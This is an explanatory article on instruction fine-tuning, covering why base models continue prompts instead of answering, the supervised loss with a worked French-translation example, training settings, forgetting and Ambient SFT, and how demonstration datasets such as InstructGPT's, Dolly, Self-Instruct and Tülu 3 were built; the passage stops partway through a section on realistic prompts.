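# Instruction fine-tuning: how training on demonstrations makes language models follow stated instructions

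## What a pretrained language model does with an instruction

Instruction fine-tuning trains a language model to carry out requests written in ordinary words. Developers start with a model that has only learned to predict text and train it further on demonstrations, which are instructions paired with responses for the model to reproduce.

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it produces a probability for every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

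p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To generate text, a program picks a next token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. During pretraining, developers train the model on next-token prediction by adjusting its parameters (its internal numerical weights) so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in a huge collection of web pages, books and code. Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, puts the usual amount of training data at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. A model with only this training is called a base model.

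Predicting text well takes a good deal of ability. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. Predicting the rest of that document requires a grasp of long multiplication, just as predicting the moves in a wide range of chess games requires knowing the rules of chess. A strong base model therefore has a lot of knowledge and skill, but simply asking it to use them may not work.

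### A request as text to continue

If someone types "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old" into GPT-3, OpenAI's base model in January 2022, it may well continue with "Please explain climate change to a six-year old", and then with the same request about the big bang. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, gave this example to a journalist that month (Kahn, 2022, *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*). InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human-written responses and human ratings, explains the moon landing. Its reply in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) begins "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw", and adds that they sent the pictures back to earth for everyone to see.

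Leike told Axios that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern, as if the words were on a random webpage. On the web, a sentence like the one about the moon landing could easily be part of a list of essay topics or classroom exercises, where the next line is another topic. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 of every 100 documents containing the sentence are lists and the other 30 continue with an explanation. A perfect predictor would then write another request about 70 times in 100. Better prediction would not fix this, because it would only bring the model closer to the true proportion. Explanations are unlikely to be the more common continuation in real documents, since clear examples of instruction-following are rare on the internet, according to course notes in Calvin University's *Training Pipeline*.

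*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, includes real outputs of this kind. Asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments in French. Asked what a list does in a piece of code, it wrote four lettered multiple-choice options and no answer. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate a point but did not select among the outputs. They report that GPT-3 answers the code question about half the time when given the same prompt.

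Later and larger base models can show the same behavior in a milder form. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both models gave the right name, but the base model had not been trained to stop after answering.

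### Prompting with examples

Users of GPT-3 got around the problem by showing the task instead of stating it. They wrote a few questions with their answers, then added the new question and left its answer blank. The most likely continuation of such text is another answer in the same form. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, or prompting with examples, and Manning's *Instruction Fine-tuning* dates its wide use to around the release of GPT-3.

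The examples change what kind of document the prompt appears to be, without changing the model's parameters. After five questions with answers, the prompt can no longer plausibly be read as a list of essay topics. Marks and colleagues describe this as conditioning, in the probability-theory sense. They cite 2021 work by Askell and colleagues, who turned a base model into a rudimentary assistant by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request.

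Prompting this way works, but it takes effort. According to the Calvin notes, users have to think about the training data and work out what a document containing their answer would look like. The examples also take up room in every prompt. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes coaxing GPT-3 with carefully engineered text. Customers seem to have adapted, since they rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions, and OpenAI had to pay people to write some before it could train the first InstructGPT models.

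Ouyang and colleagues tested how much a good prompt could improve GPT-3's responses to instructions. Two of them each spent an hour with GPT-3 competing to find the best text to put before an instruction, and the winning prefix became a baseline. Human raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points). Adding the winning prefix to GPT-3 reduced this to 71% (±4 points).

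InstructGPT was trained on rewards as well as demonstrations, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the demonstrations. But the researchers also tested a version trained only on demonstrations, and it ranked between the prefixed GPT-3 and the full InstructGPT. Prompts written for InstructGPT could also have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers tested the models on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results did not change much.

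Researchers who work with base models still put examples in the prompt. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), the main test gives the fine-tuned model only the question, but gives the base model three example questions with answers first, on the grounds that base models do not reliably follow bare instructions.

### Two objectives

Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to a misaligned training objective. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token on a webpage, while users want it to follow their instructions "helpfully and safely". Scale alone does not fix the problem. In their tests, raters preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the plain GPT-3 with 175 billion. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) likewise describes base models as text-completion models, and text completion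 as fundamentally at odds with following instructions.

The contrast is less clear for recent models than it was for GPT-3. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) measured how often several open base models answered a question at all. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered every time when given the question with no special formatting. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest rate, so the researchers called it a nearly pure base model.

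*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) offers a likely reason. Qwen2.5's pretraining data included question-and-answer pairs written by earlier, instruction-tuned Qwen models, so it had in effect been trained on demonstrations before fine-tuning. This is a hypothesis, and nobody has tested it here by retraining the model without those pairs. If it is right, comparing such a "base" model with its fine-tuned version will understate the effect of demonstrations.

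### What it takes to be specifiable

A model is specifiable to the degree that someone can determine its behaviour by describing it in words. This requires that the model be able to do what the words describe, and that it tend to treat them as a request rather than as a passage to continue.

For the frog story, GPT-3 met the first condition but not the second. Ouyang and colleagues say that it can perform such tasks with more careful prompting but rarely follows the plain instruction. InstructGPT sometimes had the opposite problem. It readily attempted requests but performed worse when an instruction contained several constraints at once, such as listing ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

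The distinction helps with an early disagreement about what fine-tuning does. In *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model*, rpglover64 (2023) asked an online forum how instruction-following develops, assuming it was a new capability. Another user, Jozdien, answered that base GPT-3 could already follow instructions if the request was formatted with the letters Q and A, though the model would then go on to invent more questions. Jozdien saw no qualitative difference between needing this format and not needing it, but rpglover64 did. Jozdien has a good case on the first condition, since the base model already had the ability. But if the user has to supply the format, the model fails the second condition.

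Fine-tuning does not guarantee the second condition either. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gives small language models a familiar task with an instruction that conflicts with the task's usual aim. A hypothetical example is a quiz question with an instruction to choose a wrong option. The paper shows models giving the standard correct answer anyway. The researchers score every output against the original answer key, so a match means the model did the usual task and ignored the instruction.

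The research literature usually uses the term "steerability" rather than "specifiable". Steerability is a measure of how closely a model's output follows changes in the prompt's instructions, though definitions vary. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024) measures how far prompts can shift a model's behaviour from its default. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) tests whether a model can reliably meet varied goals along several dimensions of a text at once, and finds that models struggle because requested changes bring unrequested side effects. A model could do well on the first measure and badly on the second if prompts changed its behaviour a lot but not in the way requested. The second measure is closer to what "specifiable" means.

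### Where instruction fine-tuning comes in training

In the standard order, training has three stages:

1. Pretraining on next-token prediction gives the model its command of language and most of its knowledge.
2. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on examples of the desired output, and instruction fine-tuning is SFT on demonstrations that cover many kinds of request.
3. Training on rewards has the model write its own responses, scores them with a learned model of human preferences or an automatic check, and makes high-scoring responses more likely.

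Post-training is the name for everything after the first stage.

InstructGPT's later training stages took far less computation than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (each is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second), while supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and training on rewards took 60. OpenAI inferred from the small amount of computation that the later training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. Later work refined this idea into the superficial alignment hypothesis.

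The proportions have since changed. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing power. In these estimates, pretraining falls from 67% of the total in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training, including reinforcement learning, rises from 5% to 55%.

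The order of training stages has also become less fixed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1-Zero by training a base model directly on rewards, with no supervised fine-tuning first. It then used R1-Zero to seed the training of its main model, R1, which did include supervised stages. Some developers in 2026 train a separate specialist model for each domain and then merge them into one, but they also begin with supervised fine-tuning.

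## The training procedure, step by step

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a Google base model with 137 billion parameters on tasks written as instructions, and called the result FLAN. An example from their paper, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, pairs the instruction "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'" with the response "Le chien court". Fine-tuning on such a pair works much like pretraining, since the model still learns by predicting the next token. The main change is that only the response tokens count toward the loss.

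### From a demonstration to an update

A program first puts the demonstration into a chat template, a fixed layout in which special tokens mark each message's start, end and sender. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which documents an open Japanese model, prints a full example. It begins with a system message containing standing information such as the model's name and the current date. The user's question follows, then a marker that opens the assistant's message, then the response, then a token that closes it. When someone later uses the model, the program supplies everything up to the assistant's marker and the model writes the rest.

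The template removes much of the guesswork described in the previous section, because every training text in this layout continues with a response.

Next, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. FLAN's vocabulary had about 32,000 entries, and recent ones can have 250,000. This example treats each word as one token, though a real tokenizer may split a French word in two. The response then has four tokens: "Le", "chien", "court" and the end-of-response token.

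The model processes the whole sequence in a single forward pass. At each position, it produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the tokens before it. Those earlier tokens always come from the demonstration, so one pass can score the entire response. For example, the model computes the probability of "chien" given that "Le" came before it, even if the model would have started with another word.

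The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model predicted the response. Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm*, give the standard form, which for one demonstration is:

L(θ) = −(1/n) · Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the instruction with its template, y₁ to yₙ are the response tokens and θ are the model's parameters. The loss is the mean negative log-probability of the response tokens, each given the instruction and the response tokens before it. A token that the model predicts with probability 1 adds zero, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The instruction appears only after the conditioning bar, so it affects the predictions but its own tokens don't count toward the loss.

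Training then changes the parameters to reduce the loss. The computer works out the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each parameter, and takes a step in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. In practice, each step averages the loss over a batch of demonstrations, and optimizers such as AdamW adjust the step size for each parameter separately.

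### A worked example

The probabilities below are invented. They show what the loss might look like for the French sentence before and after fine-tuning, using natural logarithms.

| Target token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| chien | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| court | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| end of response | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
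| **Mean** | | **1.55** | | **0.24** |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives the chance that the model writes exactly this response and stops. It rises from 0.2% to about 39%.

Nearly half of the initial loss comes from the end-of-response token. Before training, a model that had written the correct translation would have kept writing 95 times in 100, perhaps adding another sentence to translate. After training, it keeps writing only 10 times in 100. The end token also provides the strongest training signal. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the gradient pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − p, which is initially 0.95 for the end token and 0.50 for "chien".

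A model learns to stop as it learns to translate, by predicting the next token in demonstrations, which finish with an end token. If the loss left out that token, the model could learn to produce the French and still keep generating text afterwards, as Llama 3.1 405B Base did after naming the president. The LLM-jp-4 developers add a closing token to the final answer for this reason. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centric model, also includes the end token in the loss.

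### Settings in real training runs

Wei and colleagues trained FLAN for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. The total was about 246 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion in the base model's pretraining data. Training took about 60 hours on 128 TPUv3 cores (TPUs are Google's AI chips).

For the supervised stage of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on about 13,000 prompts for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. They reduced the learning rate along a cosine curve and used dropout, which randomly sets some of the model's internal values to zero during training to discourage memorization. The supervised stage took about 1/740 of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, and training on rewards took about twelve times as much as the supervised stage.

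LLM-jp-4 is a good example of an open recipe from 2026. Its developers fine-tuned two models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 32 billion, on the same mixture of demonstrations. The main settings were:

- two epochs of about 5.41 billion tokens, or 10.83 billion in total
- 64 sequences of 65,536 tokens in each step, which works out at about 2,600 steps
- a peak learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵, reached over the first 5% of training, held for the next 20% and then reduced to zero

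This is about 44 times as many tokens as FLAN used, in less than a tenth as many steps, because each step covers 512 times as much text. The learning rate has hardly changed in five years. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the peak in pretraining. Fine-tuning ran for three epochs on 128 Nvidia H200 chips.

Some developers now use far more data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports supervised fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens for its largest model, more than a thousand times FLAN's total. That is still only about 2% of the model's 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens.

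### What the method does without

Ouyang and colleagues' reward stage needed a good deal of machinery that their supervised stage did not. To build a reward model, people ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a separate model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict their preferences. The model in training then had to write its own responses, one token at a time, before the reward model could score them. The researchers also added a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Leaving aside an optional term for pretraining text, training maximized the average of:

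r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

The first term is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. The second compares the response's probability under the current model, π, with its probability under the supervised model that training started from. This penalty, whose strength depends on β, discourages large changes from the supervised model that raise the reward model's score without improving the responses.

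In supervised fine-tuning, the demonstration supplies the correct token for every position, so training needs no sampling and no reward model. This makes the method simple and reduces the compute it needs, but the model isn't trained to continue its own text. The loss also has no drift penalty, so nothing in it protects what the model learned earlier.

### Whether to train on the instruction too

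Leaving the instruction out of the loss is called masking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons: the model is meant to write responses, so training it to predict users' questions wastes part of the gradient and can make it memorize prompts.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, computed the loss on both the instruction and the response, leaving out only the template's special tokens. They compared this with computing the loss on the response alone, using 21 benchmarks. Training on the instruction often helped, especially when the dataset was small or had long instructions and short responses. In one of their datasets, the instructions were on average 24.7 times as long as the responses. Masking the instructions in such a dataset means that only about 4% of the text provides a training signal.

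One of the largest gains was on AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. With one training set of 13,533 examples, the win rate rose from 4.4% to 9.8%, which is still poor. With LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen examples, it stayed at about 33%. Shi and colleagues do not propose their method as a general replacement for masking.

*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* gives prompt tokens and response tokens separate weights in the loss, so either can be set between 0 and 1. Standard masking sets the prompt weight to 0 and the response weight to 1, while Shi and colleagues set both to 1. Across five models and three datasets, the best results came from a low-to-moderate weight on the prompt and a moderate-to-high weight on the response. Developers have mostly kept standard masking. LLM-jp-4 and Jais 3, for example,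 both mask the user's messages. In a conversation with several exchanges, Jais 3's loss covers every assistant message.

### Packing, adapters and repeated epochs

Demonstrations vary greatly in length, while hardware works best on long sequences of equal length. Padding the shorter ones with blank tokens wastes computation, so most developers instead use packing, which joins many demonstrations into one sequence. The French example might take 40 tokens with its template, so a 65,536-token sequence could hold over 1,600 like it.

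The LLM-jp-4 developers packed crudely, joining all the examples in each dataset, cutting the result every 65,536 tokens and discarding the remainder. They had to duplicate two very small datasets to fill whole sequences. Cutting this way can also split a demonstration, and the model can see unrelated examples earlier in the same sequence unless the software blocks them. *EmbGen* (2026), a method for turning documents into training questions, avoided packing to preserve the starting model's instruction-following. In LLM-jp-4's pretraining experiments, however, resetting the model's attention at document boundaries did not improve performance, but those experiments used ordinary documents, so the result may not hold for demonstrations.

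Low-rank adapters reduce the number of parameters to train. Most of a model's parameters sit in large matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of such a matrix W₀, while an adapter leaves W₀ fixed and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

W′ = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is a small number the developer chooses. Han and colleagues give the share of parameters to train as r(d + k)/(dk). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, this is 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. The EmbGen developers used a rank of 16 and put adapters on three kinds of matrix in each layer. Training with adapters needs much less memory, and removing them restores the original model exactly. However, it is less flexible, since the correction can change the matrix's output in only r independent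 directions.

The number of epochs is hard to choose because loss on held-out demonstrations can get worse while the model's responses improve. Ouyang and colleagues found that this loss began to rise after one epoch of supervised training, which is usually the signal to stop. They trained for 16 epochs because the additional training improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings, and they used the reward model's score to pick the final version.

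A likely explanation is that the loss measures the probability the model gives to one person's exact words. A model that has become very confident in its own phrasing will give a low probability to a different but equally good answer, so its loss goes up even if the answers it writes are better. Developers also repeat some data on purpose. The LLM-jp-4 developers included AnswerCarefully, a small set of safety-related demonstrations, 16 times in each of two epochs, so the model trained on it 32 times.

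### Where the procedure breaks down

A model with billions of parameters can overfit a few thousand demonstrations by memorizing them. Shi and colleagues saw this in models trained with masking. Compared with models also trained on the instructions, these models produced text closer to the training examples, and they had a lower loss on the training data but a higher loss on new demonstrations.

Forgetting can do more damage. In *Ambient LLMs*, Daras, Papachristou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four of Alibaba's Qwen3 base models on about 21,000 demonstrations and tested them on eight benchmarks. Plain supervised fine-tuning greatly improved scores on IFEval, which tests whether responses follow explicit instructions. But each model scored lower after fine-tuning on six or seven of the eight benchmarks. The largest model's score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 28.9 to 21.8.

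More epochs worsened the trade-off. On a larger set of 215,000 demonstrations, going from two epochs to six raised the IFEval score from 71.0 to 80.8 but lowered all seven other scores. The score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 37.3 to 30.0. InstructGPT's 16 epochs may have caused similar losses that raters didn't notice, because they were judging how well a response met a request.

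A common defense against forgetting is replay, which mixes text from earlier training into the demonstrations. A quarter of the tokens in Jais 3's supervised fine-tuning were replay. Replay uses computation on old material and requires access to it, which people who fine-tune someone else's model often lack.

The loss also gives every response token the same weight. In "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", the first five words repeat the question and only the last one answers it, but "Tokyo" counts no more than "of". In a long calculation, one wrong digit can ruin the result while barely affecting the average loss. Weighting tokens equally also gives longer demonstrations more influence. The Jais 3 developers average over all the response tokens in a step, so a response of 1,000 tokens has 250 times the influence of the four-token French one. Averaging within each response first would give the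 demonstrations equal influence, but each token in a long response would then count for less.

Errors can also build up once the model writes on its own. In the worked example, the trained model gives "chien" a probability of 0.90 after "Le". But it starts with "Le" only 60% of the time, and the demonstration doesn't show how to continue after a different first word. The risk of a mistake grows with the length of the response. If a model had an independent 1% chance of making a mistake at each token, it would have less than a 1% chance of writing 500 tokens without a mistake. This exaggerates the problem, because many mistakes are harmless and a model can recover from others, but each mistake can take the model further from the texts it trained on.

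After extensive training on long tasks, the small K2-Horizon models tended to fall into loops, repeating the same text. The developers therefore added a short stage after supervised fine-tuning, in which the 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models learned from pairs of better and worse continuations. These pairs were drawn from the models' own looping outputs, which ordinary demonstrations do not include.

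### Ambient SFT

Supervised fine-tuning can limit forgetting by adding a penalty for drifting from the base model. But the base model is a poor guide to the behavior that fine-tuning should change. Shi and colleagues tried such a penalty to reduce overfitting and found that it weakened instruction-following. Ambient SFT, which Daras and colleagues introduced in November 2026, keeps the penalty but applies it to blurred versions of the base and fine-tuned models' predictions.

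The blurring uses temperature, a number T that makes a probability distribution flatter. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Ambient SFT keeps a frozen copy of the base model and adds a second term to the loss:

L_ambient = L_SFT + λ · KL(p_base at temperature T ‖ p_θ at temperature T)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when they are identical. At T = 1, the new term pulls the model towards the base model's ordinary predictions. As T grows, all distributions become nearly uniform, so the term vanishes and leaves only plain fine-tuning. Daras and colleagues used T = 2.5 in their instruction-tuning experiments.

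The end token in the worked example shows why this helps. For simplicity, we can treat the choice after "court" as stopping or continuing. The base model stops with probability 0.05 and the fine-tuned model with probability 0.90, so at T = 1 the divergence is about 1.99, a heavy penalty for a change that training was meant to produce. At T = 2.5, the probabilities of stopping become about 0.24 and 0.71, and the divergence drops to 0.47. The penalty for changing the first choice is now much smaller, but the term still encourages the fine-tuned model to keep the base model's broad ranking of the alternatives.

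Three quarters of the training steps use only the ordinary loss. The rest use only the temperature term, which needs an extra forward pass through the frozen copy. Training takes about 1.1 times as much compute as before and needs none of the original pretraining data.

The scores below are for the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. TriviaQA is another test of factual knowledge, and GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems.

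| Qwen3-4B | IFEval | MATH | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.5 | 43.5 | 81.9 | 60.4 |
| Plain SFT | 76.3 | 36.4 | 80.2 | 51.4 |
| Ambient SFT | 71.0 | 42.2 | 82.9 | 57.5 |
| Ambient SFT, temperature set per data source | 77.1 | 43.4 | 85.3 | 55.6 |

Ambient SFT recovers most of what plain fine-tuning lost, but using a single temperature reduces instruction-following somewhat. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same effect, scoring 62.7 on IFEval with Ambient SFT and 71.9 without it. Daras and colleagues traced the problem to their training data, which came from 21 sources that the base model predicted with varying success. Choosing a separate temperature for each source closed or nearly closed the gap on the three Qwen3 models they tried.

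Across the four Qwen3 models, Ambient SFT beat plain fine-tuning by an average of 8.0% to 20.3% over the eight benchmarks. Much of this gain comes from avoiding damage, since the untouched base models also beat plain fine-tuning on the same average, by 5.7% to 9.1%. The temperature explains only part of the gain. On the smallest model, where Ambient SFT gained 20.3%, the same kind of penalty at T = 1 gained 17.0%. Temperature mattered more when the researchers trained a different model on worked reasoning, where the penalty at T = 1 made the results 7.3% worse than plain fine-tuning and Ambient SFT made them 3.5% better.

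## How the demonstrations are collected

Instruction fine-tuning needs thousands to millions of demonstrations, and the web contains few that developers can use without changes. Han and colleagues sort the ways of getting them into three groups: people write them, a stronger model writes them, or a model helps to write its own. Large datasets often combine these sources, and developers then filter the result.

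### Demonstrations written by people

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company, to write the demonstrations for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues selected them with a screening test. Applicants flagged sensitive passages and ranked model outputs, and the researchers compared these choices with their own. Applicants also wrote responses to delicate prompts, and the researchers rated these from 1 to 7. Finally, applicants named the cultural groups and topics for which they could recognize sensitive speech. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement with the researchers and an average rating of 6 for the written responses.

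Because customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions, the contractors had to write the first prompts as well as the responses. They wrote three kinds:

- Plain prompts could contain any task the contractor thought of, as long as the tasks varied.
- Few-shot prompts paired an instruction, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet", with several example tweets and their correct labels.
- User-based prompts followed the uses that customers had described when they applied for access to OpenAI's models. To keep the applications anonymous, a separate contractor first turned them into vague task descriptions.

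OpenAI trained an early InstructGPT on this data and released it as a beta in early 2021. Customers could now give a model plain instructions, and their prompts could supply the later datasets. The researchers took prompts only from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where OpenAI notified users that it might train on what they typed. They dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept at most 200 from each user, and filtered the training prompts for personal information. They also split the data by user, so nobody's prompts appeared in both the training set and the test set. Otherwise, if a customer had sent many versions of one request, near-copies of training prompts could have ended up in the test set.

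Customers' prompts made up most of the data for training on rewards but little of the supervised data. Of the 12,725 prompts in the supervised training set, contractors wrote 11,295 and customers 1,430. The prompts are less varied than these numbers suggest, because the researchers made several training examples from each few-shot instruction by sampling different sets of worked examples. The responses were short, averaging 38 tokens for contractors' prompts and 88 for customers'. Including the validation data, the prompts and responses total about 6.5 million tokens, and responses make up less than a tenth of that. K2-Horizon's supervised fine-tuning used about 50,000 times as much text.

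The main weakness of human-written demonstrations is that the model learns the judgment of a small group. The contractors had to infer what a customer wanted from the prompt alone, and they skipped prompts that were too unclear. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, then reversed this order for the final evaluations. Even after screening, the contractors agreed on which output was better only about 73% of the time. About 96% of the data was in English.

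OpenAI kept its demonstrations private, but two open counterparts appeared in April 2023. For one of them, Dolly, the software company Databricks held a contest in which more than 5,000 employees wrote about 15,000 demonstrations. These covered tasks such as brainstorming, summarizing and answering questions about a passage. Databricks told employees not to use AI to write the demonstrations, partly because OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its models' outputs to build competing models. The topics reflect the interests of one company's staff, and many of the passages came from Wikipedia and may contain its errors.

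OpenAssistant relied on more than 13,000 volunteers to build a collection of about 161,000 messages in 35 languages. One volunteer wrote a prompt, others wrote competing replies or continued the conversation, and others rated the results. This avoided paying for each response, but the organizers had little control over who took part. In a survey of contributors, 89% were men and the median age was 26.

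### Demonstrations a model writes for itself

Self-Instruct replaces most of the human writing with a loop. Wang (2025), in *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models*, presents it as a way for a language model to generate its own instruction data and then train on it. Wang and colleagues first published the method in 2022, using the base version of GPT-3. It has five steps:

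1. The researchers write 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one example.
2. A program shows GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, and GPT-3 continues the list with new ones.
3. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task.
4. It writes an example input and answer. For classification tasks, it writes the possible labels first and then an input to fit each one, because otherwise it tends to produce inputs that all have the same label.
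5. The program filters the results, adds the surviving tasks to the pool and returns to step 2.

Step 2 puts to use GPT-3's tendency to continue a list of instructions with more of them.

The main filter uses ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The program keeps a new instruction only if its score against every instruction in the pool is below 0.7. It also discards instructions that mention things a text model cannot handle, such as images. It discards examples that repeat an input with a different answer. The loop produced about 52,000 instructions with about 82,000 examples from 175 seed tasks.

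These filters don't check whether an answer is right. When the researchers examined 200 of the generated instructions, 92% described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct. In 54% of the examples, the instruction, input and answer were all free of faults. Training GPT-3 on this data still greatly improved its ability to follow instructions.

Stanford researchers used a simplified version of the Self-Instruct loop to make Alpaca in March 2023. They started from the same 175 seed tasks but had text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that already followed instructions, write the new tasks and answers. This gave them 52,000 demonstrations for less than $500. Fine-tuning Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on them cost less than $100. Unlike the model in Self-Instruct, LLaMA learned from a stronger model's responses instead of its own.

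### Demonstrations from teacher models

A teacher model is a model whose responses are used to train another model. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, combined data from teacher models and from people in Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the developers surveyed public datasets and reviewed each one by hand, looking for variety, useful skills, and a clear origin and license. This gave them a pool of 23.3 million prompts, of which they used 939,344 for supervised fine-tuning.

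| Type of prompt | Number used | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 334,252 | 35.6% |
| Coding | 142,275 | 15.1% |
| General chat | 116,872 | 12.4% |
| Safety and refusals | 110,983 | 11.8% |
| Knowledge recall | 104,982 | 11.2% |
| Multilingual | 100,000 | 10.6% |
| Precise instruction-following | 29,980 | 3.2% |

OpenMathInstruct 2, a math collection, supplied 94% of the pool, but the developers took only 50,000 of its 22 million prompts for the mixture. They took 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and OpenAI's models. The two human-written chat datasets, OpenAssistant and No Robots, together make up less than 2% of the mixture.

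Where public data was lacking, the developers had a model write new prompts from the viewpoints of invented people. For example, asking for a math problem that a chemist might pose should produce a different problem than asking for one that a baker might pose. Varying the person helps reduce repetition, a common weakness of data written by a model that is given the same request many times. These persona datasets supply about 285,000 prompts, or 30% of the mixture.

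The developers kept many responses that people or strong models had already written. For the persona prompts, GPT-4o wrote the math solutions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python programs. The developers removed empty messages and those containing keywords such as "OpenAI", which could teach Tülu to name the wrong company as its maker. To set the proportions of the general mixture, they first trained models only on math to see how high the math scores could go, then adjusted the mixture to get closer to that level.

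The institute's next major recipe, Olmo 3, used about twice as much data. Its supervised dataset, Dolci, has about 2 million prompts with responses, according to *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). *Olmo 3* (2025) describes replacing older responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. Prompts from real users stay useful for years, so their responses can be improved whenever a better teacher model comes out. *WILDCHAT-50M* (2025) applied the same idea without collecting any new prompts. It used other models to answer the existing WildChat prompts, and its training mixture includes 246,750 of the resulting conversations.

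Olmo 3's developers also put instruction data and worked reasoning into midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In a comparison using the same number of tokens, this raised the base model's average test score from 48.8 to 50.7. Like Qwen2.5, a model trained this way is not strictly a base model.

Open recipes in 2026 vary widely in how many demonstrations they use. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) uses about 118,000 demonstrations, half of them with written-out reasoning, to adapt a model to one language. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) states that recent general models require millions of examples.

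Lambert describes 2026 recipes that merge specialist models into one final model by using the specialists as its teachers. Xiaomi introduced this method with MiMo-V2-Flash, and DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra also use it. In this stage, called on-policy distillation, the final model generates the responses and the specialists supply the token probabilities it should move towards. The final model therefore learns how to continue its own text, which ordinary demonstrations do not teach.

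The most common problem with teacher data is that the student model learns to reproduce the teacher's mistakes and style along with its correct answers. It can pick up other traits as well. A student may also copy a teacher's style without gaining its knowledge, a separate problem that researchers have studied in imitations of proprietary models.

### Prompts that resemble real use

By 2022, researchers had already made millions of demonstrations from existing language datasets. FLAN used templates to turn such datasets into instructions, and T0 was a similar collection. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether this kind of data could replace their contractors' work.

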